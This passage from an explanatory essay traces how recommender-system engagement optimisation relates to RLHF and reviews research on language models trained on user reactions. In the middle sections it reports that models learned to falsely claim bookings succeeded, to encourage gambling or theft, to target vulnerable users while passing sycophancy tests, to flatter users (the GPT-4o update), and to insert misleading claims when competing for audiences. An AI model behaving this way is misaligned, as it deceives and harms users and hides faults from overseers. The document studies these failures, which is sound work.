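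That argument explains why a small result could hide a large effect, but it isn't evidence that the large effect exists. The experiments rule out that a few weeks on a typical feed will transform most people's politics, and the X experiment makes it hard to claim that feeds have no effect on people's views.

Field experiments on political opinions are less informative about the changes in preference that Russell and the simulations describe, because an opinion on the war in Ukraine is different from a taste for certain kinds of video. To measure taste, researchers could assign people to different recommenders for a year, then offer everyone the same menu and see what they choose. They would also need to check whether the people whose tastes had changed went on to click more. Outside researchers could do this with a browser extension and a lot of money. To find out whether a recommender *learns*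 to cause such changes, researchers would need to train one version to maximize immediate clicks and another to maximize clicks over several months, then compare their users. Only a platform could do that at full scale.

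## What alignment researchers wrote about recommenders, and why they asked for comparisons

Alignment researchers' papers and posts from 2016 onward contain little evidence that they designed RLHF to avoid repeating what went wrong with click-trained feeds. Some of the people who developed RLHF did write about clicks and news feeds, but they gave practical reasons for asking for comparisons, mainly that people find it easier to compare things consistently than to score them consistently.

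Researchers citing earlier work or giving it as their reason is good evidence that it influenced them. A similarity between methods is weaker evidence. BPR and reward models use the same formula, but it dates from 1952, so researchers in either field could have adopted it independently.

### Clicks in a list of safety problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on this paper and, a year later, on the RLHF paper.

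"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office, but its passage on feedback loops describes an advertising system that uses clicks to judge which ads are most useful. The system displays popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so a briefly popular ad can stay dominant permanently.

Suppose two ads are equally useful, and people click either one 2% of the time in normal type and 3% of the time in large type. After 1,000 showings each in normal type, one ad happens to get 25 clicks and the other 15. The system then shows the first ad in large type, and it gets about 30 clicks per 1,000 showings, while the other gets about 20. This difference looks like evidence that the first ad is better, but the system's layout caused it.

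Amodei and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law. The problem is narrower than the one people now associate with recommenders, because nobody in the example regrets a click or changes their tastes. An engineer could fix it by showing both ads in the same type for a while. The team thought companies could usually catch such loops in testing or replace the system, at the cost of some revenue.

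"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" even says that systems that only output a recommendation to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike machines that control industrial processes. Its example is speech systems, so the passage may not have been meant to cover news feeds. Still, the paper is hard to read as a warning about recommenders.

Another part of the paper is closer to the later argument. Ideally, the robot's owner would judge its work after carefully inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so engineers use quicker signals, such as whether the owner seems happy when they walk in. A robot can do well on that signal by hiding the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested asking for the careful judgement occasionally and training the system to learn when the quicker signals predict it. They called the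 general problem scalable oversight.

Facebook's surveys illustrate the idea. A click is the signal that is easy to collect, and a considered answer to "was this worth your time?" is closer to a careful evaluation. Amodei and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but Christiano made a loosely similar one six months later.

### Christiano's proposal for the news feed

In *Optimizing the news feed*, Christiano (2016) separated the question of what a feed should optimize for from the question of how to optimize for it. He proposed that platforms learn what users would endorse on reflection. A platform would survey people about the content they want to see, use machine learning to predict their answers, and use those predictions to choose posts.

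The readers who replied online readily saw the need. One complained that Facebook kept showing them the most inflammatory people because their eyes lingered there, for reasons they didn't approve of on reflection. Another, who had worked at Facebook, went further and argued that optimizing for clicks changes what users think is important. This reader wrote that understanding the word "optimization" was enough evidence that this was happening. More evidence is needed, because a system can also raise clicks by finding better items for people without changing what they think is important.

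The most substantial disagreement was about money. Christiano expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in his direction over the next decade, and thought it would probably be a bad sign if they didn't. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, asked what would make them do it. Christiano answered that companies care about their public image, especially with people they hope to hire, so Facebook would look bad if Google served its users' considered preferences and Facebook didn't. He added that owners and engineers sometimes do things because they think it will make the world better, provided the cost is modest.

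Dai doubted that either reason would carry a company very far. Facebook must have seen the complaints coming for years, so what it had already done was the best guide to what it would do. It was running a panel of users who rated posts, but it also checked every change to the feed for its effect on engagement, time spent and advertising revenue. Dai picked out three things that seemed new in Christiano's proposal:

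- The system would optimize only for users' preferences, and Dai expected Facebook to keep a way of overriding those when they hurt revenue.
- It would aim at preferences on reflection, and Dai presumed that Facebook had reasons for not having done more of this already.
- It might predict each person's preferences separately, which Dai thought would expose Facebook to more accusations of creating filter bubbles.

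Christiano conceded that Facebook's behaviour had probably got worse as it tried to make more money, but he thought that in the long run services like it would maximize total welfare and then take a share, for instance as a payment. Dai pointed out that economists have many models in which a market fails to maximize total welfare, including the standard model of monopoly.

An invented example shows what they disagreed about. Suppose a calmer feed would be worth $10 a year to each user and would cost the platform $2 per user in lost advertising. If each user paid $5 a year for it, both sides would gain. But if the service is free and everyone's friends are already on it, the platform may have no way to collect the $5 and little risk of losing users, so the calmer feed would only cost it money.

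### How the forecast turned out

Christiano thought it more than 50% likely that within five years, or by about the end of 2021, some Google or Facebook service would survey people in detail about what content they wanted and explicitly optimize for their answers.

Taken literally, this came true at both Facebook and Google. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, Facebook surveyed a panel of users to train the model behind its "meaningful interactions" and used the model's predictions in its ranking. Stray describes how YouTube, which Google owns, defined "user satisfaction" as more than watch time.

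Dai's scepticism also proved justified. Both companies kept behaviour in the score, and Facebook weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts after the demotion reduced visits, which is close to the override Dai had described.

A Facebook company post quoted in Digiday's *‘Showing people what they want’* described the best feed as a combination of what people say they like and what the data says they like. Mosseri had defended showing people what they most want to see as both right and good for business. Dai asked what happens when those two reasons conflict, and the weaker version of the demotion is a fair answer.

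None of this shows that Christiano's post influenced the platforms. Facebook was already asking users to choose between stories in 2015.

The post was probably not the origin of RLHF, although Christiano was behind both and the method is similar: ask people occasionally, train a model to predict their answers, and optimize the predictions. The scalable oversight discussion had already described this method in June 2016, using a cleaning robot instead of a feed. The dates fit better with Christiano applying an idea from alignment research to Facebook than with his learning it from Facebook's mistakes.

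### Why the 2017 experiment used comparisons

Christiano and colleagues started from the problem that a goal can be hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human's. People can usually still recognize a good performance, so the team built a system that only needs them to do that.

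Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in a simulated world and learns to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The system cuts short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person to compare. It also trains several reward models, each on a different sample of all the answers so far, and sends their new predictions back to the agent. The system selects the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

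Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and answers took three to five seconds on average. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

In a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were weaker in Atari games, where agents had learned a good deal in most games after 5,500 answers but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour, without writing a formula for a backflip.

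The team said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also tested whether comparisons would help without human inconsistency, by having a computer supply either exact comparisons or exact scores. In the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because scores there vary enormously in size and are hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced scores to little more than their sign, neither form was consistently better. So part of the advantage was statistical and would have remained even if people gave perfect scores.

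The other concern was the cost of human feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The team estimated that the 5,000 answers used to train an Atari agent took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Asking for even less feedback would therefore have saved little.

They chose the length of the clips for the same reason. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, but with longer clips the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team picked roughly the shortest length at which this proportional growth began, which got the most information out of each minute of a contractor's time.

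Contractors give each answer in three to five seconds, about as long as someone might watch a TikTok video before swiping past it. Although they are asked for a comparison, they don't deliberate much, and their answers are a long way from what a person would endorse on reflection. The answers still differ from swipes because the contractor has instructions, sees both options and gets nothing out of either clip, so there is no temptation to keep watching.

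The team also did not think that asking people for comparisons made a reward model safe to optimize. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The agent was exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. The team addressed this by collecting comparisons throughout training.

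### The missing link to click data

Christiano and colleagues mostly credit work in preference-based reinforcement learning, where researchers had been training agents on people's rankings and comparisons for several years. They followed the basic approach of two papers by Riad Akrour and others, and took their way of asking questions largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. They cite no work on recommender systems. The nearest things to consumer software in their references are programs in which people breed pictures or design animations by picking the ones they like.

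The RLHF team cites a paper by Amodei and colleagues that mentions clicks. They cite it both for the general worry about misspecified goals and for the strange behaviour that results from optimizing only part of a reward. But they took the general problem from it, and their own examples are robots and games.

Research on "dueling bandits" is a more promising link. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and sees the payoff each time. In the dueling version, the learner tries two options at once and finds out only which one won. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the problem in 2009 with search engines in mind. Joachims had also led the eye-tracking study that found clicks misleading as scores but fairly good as comparisons.

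The search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see whose results people click. If a user clicks three results from method A and one from method B, A wins that round. Because the results share a page, the engine can balance their positions and avoid much of the bias toward clicking the top results. Over many rounds, the wins show which method people prefer, without the engine having to treat a click as a score.

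So one group of researchers did get from clicks to learning by comparison, and published the result eight years before the RLHF paper. Christiano and colleagues don't cite that work either. It may have reached them indirectly, through the papers on preference-based reinforcement learning that they built on, but their references don't show that it did. Both fields did find in practice that people's relative judgements are more reliable than their absolute ones.

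### Why choices alone don't reveal preferences

Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper, helped turn the method into a general plan for alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training reward models on users' feedback for much harder tasks, with earlier AI systems helping people evaluate later ones. To judge a fantasy novel written by an AI, for example, a person might use other AI systems to summarize the plot and check how the characters develop. The plan assumes that people can usually evaluate a result more easily than produce it.

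They don't discuss clicks, advertising or feeds. Their examples of bad proxies come from machine-learning research, such as automatic scores for translations and generated images. They come closest to discussing recommenders when they remark that selecting music for someone offers fewer opportunities for damage than cleaning a room.

Leike and colleagues do, however, cite a theoretical reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of what people want. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's rewards from what the person does. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because a person who doesn't care what happens could do anything. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that the problem can't be solved without assumptions about how rational the person is.

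Suppose someone chooses a celebrity scandal over a lecture 88% of the time. Let $r_s$ and $r_l$ be how much they value each, β how strongly their values guide their choices, and t any pull toward the scandal that has nothing to do with its value to them, such as habit or temptation. With the same function σ that BPR uses,

$$P(\text{scandal}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r_s - r_l) + t\bigr)$$

All of these explanations give 88%:

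| What is going on | β | $r_s - r_l$ | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value the scandal more and choose accordingly | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| They value both equally and choose from habit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| They value the lecture more but find the scandal tempting | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| They value the lecture more and reliably choose what they value less | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The expression inside the brackets equals 2 in every row. Watching a million more choices would give a more precise estimate of the 88% but wouldn't favour any row over another. The last row is silly, and most people would rule it out at once, but they would be relying on what they already believe about human beings, because nothing in the record of choices counts against it.

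Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not enough to identify what they value. The explanation "this person has no preferences and simply behaves this way" is about as simple as any, because it needs only a description of the behaviour. An explanation that separates real values from human weaknesses has to describe both, so choosing the simplest explanation can mean rejecting the correct one.

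With certain assumptions, a learner can infer what a person values. Leike and colleagues mention that this is possible if the person is fully rational and the learner can choose a series of tasks for them, and that some weaker assumptions also help. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves is another such assumption, but they still recommended surveying users as well.

This argument does not prove that statements are better than behaviour, because pressing a button marked "left is better" is also behaviour. An annotator might press it out of habit, or because the left-hand answer is longer, and the same formula would apply, with t standing for that bias. Christiano and colleagues assumed that, apart from occasional random answers, people tend to pick the clip they think is better. That is reasonable for a contractor watching a simulated robot hop, but much less so for somebody choosing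 what to watch in bed. The case for deliberate comparisons therefore depends on how the question is asked and who answers it, so researchers have to test it experimentally in each setting.

Leike and colleagues saw advantages both in stating preferences and in showing them through behavior. For someone who wants coffee every morning at eight, telling an assistant is much easier than demonstrating it by making coffee at that time for several days. But people are often unaware of many of their preferences, and may find it easier to reveal those by choosing.

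### Recommenders as a project for alignment researchers

By 2019 recommenders had gone from a passing example to a proposed field of work. Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to find the most effective ways to do good, that the largest feeds optimize measures that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They wanted recommenders to serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. For example, they suggested a monthly summary of how a user had divided their time among topics such as politics and sport, with controls for setting the division they would prefer.

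Vendrov and Nixon mainly argued that work on recommenders would teach researchers things that would later help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Because recommenders have billions of users, researchers could quickly test ideas on real human goals instead of in toy worlds. Companies and intelligence agencies also constantly attack recommenders to manipulate the rankings. Vendrov and Nixon considered this a better test of robustness than any laboratory could arrange.

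Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the harm. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix users spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on those services, or 100 million years of human time every year. If poorly aligned recommendations made that time 1% worse, the annual loss would be equivalent to a million years of healthy life. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon thought the true harm could be a hundred times larger or smaller. They also guessed that fixing recommenders might solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem, though they could imagine worlds in which the figure was 0.1% or 90%.

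The researchers also listed ways that success could backfire. People who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand over power to more capable systems on which the same techniques fail. A feed that can reduce anger can also increase it, and reducing anger might suppress justified anger, such as anger about a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

Vendrov and Nixon's essay originally presented addiction, political radicalization and damaged relationships as results of recommenders. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, checked the four sources behind this. Two were news articles, one was a paper about what users believe Facebook's algorithm does, and one was a paper about phones and cognitive capacity that didn't single out recommenders. He was unconvinced either way about whether there was a major problem. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the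 evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument, which they felt didn't depend on that evidence. Shah doubted that argument too. He replied that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should work on whatever helps most with that, and he didn't expect it to be recommenders.

#### The Netflix engineer's question

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that the essay's central question, why recommenders aren't already aligned, made no sense without a way to measure alignment. The engineer said people would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, and asked how anyone would know if it improved.

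Another reader answered that recommenders didn't always meet even this low bar. They had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted. They suggested asking whether people are better off because the recommender exists. This is a better test than comparing it with random videos, since without a good recommendation people would often do something else.

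The engineer also asked whether Netflix would have misjudged what people want if it recommended what they say they want and more of them cancelled. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, whatever people watch, so the engineer argued that its interests match its members' unless people spend their own money badly. This is a good reply to the claim that every recommender profits from wasted time. It works less well for feeds funded by advertising, where the company benefits from each extra minute whether or not the user is later glad of it.

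#### Training on too few judgements

Vendrov replied to Shah that optimizing for people's considered judgement after the fact would probably do a lot of good even if recommenders weren't causing any particular problem. Shah answered with a series of hypothetical examples of failures.

In one scenario, a company collects thousands of such judgements, as many as it can afford, and trains a reward model on them. The model learns that people appreciate encouragement to do what they want, but it has seen no extreme cases, so it gives high scores to posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves. In another, the people who supplied the judgements aren't typical, and the feed becomes nearly useless to everyone who just wanted mindless fun. In a third, the judgements themselves are bad. People strike out everything that seems unvirtuous, the feed becomes dull, and they stop using it.

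Small samples are a serious worry for anybody who prefers deliberate labels. Clicks are biased, but a platform has them for almost every kind of post, including the strange ones. A few thousand careful judgements may be much more accurate on average but still leave the reward model with too little data to score many kinds of post reliably, and optimization tends to find the ones it scores too high. Christiano and colleagues had met a small version of this problem in Pong. They could keep asking people to judge new behaviour because the agent ran in a simulator, whereas a feed shows its new behaviour to the public.

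Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about whether existing recommenders plan ahead. Vendrov believed the small but growing share trained with reinforcement learning could carry out new and complex sequences of actions toward a goal. Shah thought nearly all such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. A system that does this could still influence people, but it would be less likely to invent the kind of strategy for changing them seen in the simulations.

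### Borrowing from alignment to fix feeds

Two years later, Vendrov and Nixon wrote a research paper on the subject with three others. (Their employer had decided to leave both their names off earlier published versions.) *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls clickbait one of the earliest recognized examples of a misaligned recommender and describes how companies dealt with it. Yahoo and Facebook first measured how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, Facebook and others paid people to label examples of clickbait and trained classifiers on the labels, which worked better than the hand-made measures alone.

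Recommender engineers had turned to deliberate human labels for their own reasons. Those labels sorted posts into categories rather than comparing them, but like comparisons, they served to capture an idea that no formula based on behaviour had managed to express.

Stray and colleagues found that many repairs follow the same three steps: someone notices and names a bad outcome, the company builds a way to detect it, and engineers adjust the ranking. They object that this process is slow and reactive. They also object that it favours problems the designers and their friends happen to notice, and that it can replace one problem with another that is harder to measure. For example, a company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent gets less clickbait but possibly more addiction.

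Their alternative explicitly draws on alignment research, so the influence here runs from alignment to recommenders. One proposal is to show people a summary of their recommendations and usage over the past month, give them time to think, and ask how well it matches their goals. In support, they cite arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics that informed, unhurried judgements are better than immediate ones, and research in which people reported watching more television than they later endorsed. These are reasons to try the idea, but they don't test it. They also describe the evidence that recommenders create filter bubbles as weak.

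Deliberate feedback can be a user's reflection on the past month or a three-second choice between two clips. In a monthly review, the right person judges something that matters to them, but they give one answer for thousands of recommendations, with no indication of which ones were responsible for it. A quick comparison gives an answer about a specific pair and costs less than a cent. RLHF grew out of these quick comparisons, although much of the argument against optimizing for engagement relies on slower reflection.

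### Engagement in the laboratories' own policies

The companies that train language models on human judgements have adopted the warning about engagement, at least in public. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came to do, rather than by clicks or time spent. It added that it also paid attention to whether they came back. Returning is also a form of engagement, though a slower one that is harder to raise with a teasing headline.

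In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic warned that media and apps optimized for engagement can fail to serve people's long-term interests. It wanted Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

Anthropic's wording is clear evidence that experience with feeds has influenced what at least one laboratory says it wants from a model. But the wording covers how the model should behave, not whether to train it on clicks or comparisons. A company can decline to maximize the time users spend with its models and still train them on users' thumbs-up ratings.

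## Language models trained on their users' reactions

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, emoji, or whether someone kept typing. Like clicks, these signals are plentiful and easy to collect. But a chatbot may exploit them more easily than a feed exploits clicks, because it writes each reply for the person who will rate it, while a feed only chooses among existing posts.

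### Four settings with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

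They built four settings:

- In "therapy-talk", users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft and wanted the chatbot to approve of it. The model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist, was considering selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory straight so that nobody would notice.
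- In "booking-assistance", users wanted a flight, a hotel room or a table, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In "action-advice", users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often.
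- In "political-questions", the model learned to agree strongly with whatever politics a question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, also developed it.

Action-advice comes closest to the claim that recommenders gain by changing their users, because the model's advice changed what people did and this raised its later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", since it mostly exploits users' existing weaknesses rather than changing their values in a lasting way. When they trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable, and the models were not noticeably more harmful than ones trained over one or two steps.

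### Targeting a small minority

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk because many people would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, with users who didn't. The model could read notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps, and these described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

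Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everybody else sensible advice.

The word "gullible" is a strong hint, so the researchers also tried weaker ones, using an even mix of the two groups. When the notes differed only in whether someone liked red or blue, the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to infer the user's group from the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

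Public tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity after training as before. This makes sense, because the test questions don't contain whatever cue triggers the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in existing safety data, made up of people's comparisons between responses. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was going away.

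The other remedy used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In booking-assistance, it stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model talked more users out of booking. The filter often let these conversations through, although its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive.

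As with the simulated feeds, the researchers designed the users, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies. They do show that ordinary training can teach a model to give such replies if some users reward them, even if the model has already had safety training. The training method may also have given gameable users extra influence, since it used only the conversations with the most extreme ratings.

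The simulated conversations also end before the user would discover the harm. A real traveller would learn of the missing booking by the time they reached the airport, and might complain or stop using the product. A company that tracked complaints or cancellations might then notice the problem, but it would miss it if it trained only on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after the reply. Complaints and cancellations are less likely to reveal that a chatbot encouraged someone to keep gambling, because the user may never blame the chatbot.

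### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a related problem with real users. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

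Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. It gave the users' favourable response more weight than the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

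By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more cautious and describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially thought that these changes may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

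Neither statement describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal. The incident is therefore better evidence against relying on users' immediate approval to decide what to release than against training on thumbs. OpenAI writes that its A/B tests measure thumbs, usage patterns and users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons. If the test in this case included such comparisons, users' deliberate choices also failed to reveal the problem. Someone who compares two answers to their own question may prefer the flattering one.

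### Training for longer conversations and more hearts

Some companies train chatbots on engagement itself. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe reward models that the company trained on users' behaviour. The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models with having none:

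| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. The paper's summary links conversations up to 70% longer to a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the version with the best retention in these results lengthened conversations by only 17%. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an older chatbot: users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer sessions. The Zo finding is a correlation, while Chai's comes from an experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of tempting feeds also predicts that longer sessions can eventually drive people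 away.

Retention is probably the better measure, but people may return without being glad they did. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Training a reward model to predict four-star replies barely changed conversation length. Training one to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that the ratings were more useful for avoiding bad replies than for choosing among good ones.

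At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that had learned from annotators' comparisons. Then they tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

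| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. According to the paper's summary, training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

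People often gave a heart as they left a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily optimized model learned this pattern and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A model trained on conversation length, another form of user feedback, would presumably learn to avoid goodbyes and ask more questions.

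### Company practice in 2026

Meta's later character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger were trained less directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that data on thumbs-ups and on whether users continued the conversation were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer, so a reward model learned to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues used predictions of these reactions only to help choose training examples.

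Deliberate comparisons can serve an engagement target as well as clicks can. These models' main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, but the annotators judged which reply was more engaging, and the company chose models by how much people used them. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use, the best by 19.4% per active user.

Reward models trained on comparisons can also give higher scores to a chatbot that people use less. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on internal conversations had scored the older version higher. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning.

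Slingshot AI optimizes Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for whether people return the next day. According to *SAGE* (2026), software rewrites the chatbot's instructions, clinicians review the candidates, and the company tests them on real users. The company rejects any version that does worse on its safety or sycophancy tests, then chooses the remaining version with the best return rate. Rejecting those versions is sensible, but the experiments with gameable users show that a model can pass such tests and still treat a few people badly. Next-day return is also an ambiguous goal for a therapeutic product, since people may come back because it helped them or because they have become dependent on it.

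### Competing for an audience

Language models can also write for audiences who never talk to them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read two versions and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning versions. In the variant shown here, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another model then checked the messages against the original product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles:

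| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

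The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Llama's posts became more popular but less likely to contain disinformation. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. Still, most of the harms El and Zou measured, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased.

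In a check of one result, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show whether training on human choices would have produced the same amount of deception.

The audience voted by comparing pairs of messages, the format that RLHF uses. But they saw only the messages, so they could not tell when a detail was invented. Showing them the product description might have helped more than changing how they voted.

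### Paid comparisons also reward agreement

Sharma and others found in 2023 that people comparing responses were more likely to prefer ones that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. In a 2024 study with human participants, Wen and others found that RLHF could teach models to mislead annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. So some of the best evidence from human studies that models learn to mislead the people judging them concerns annotators, who are supposed to be a safer source of feedback than users.

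Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a mild bias in comparisons can become a strong one in a model. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply gets the same reward and every correction gets another, ideal training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

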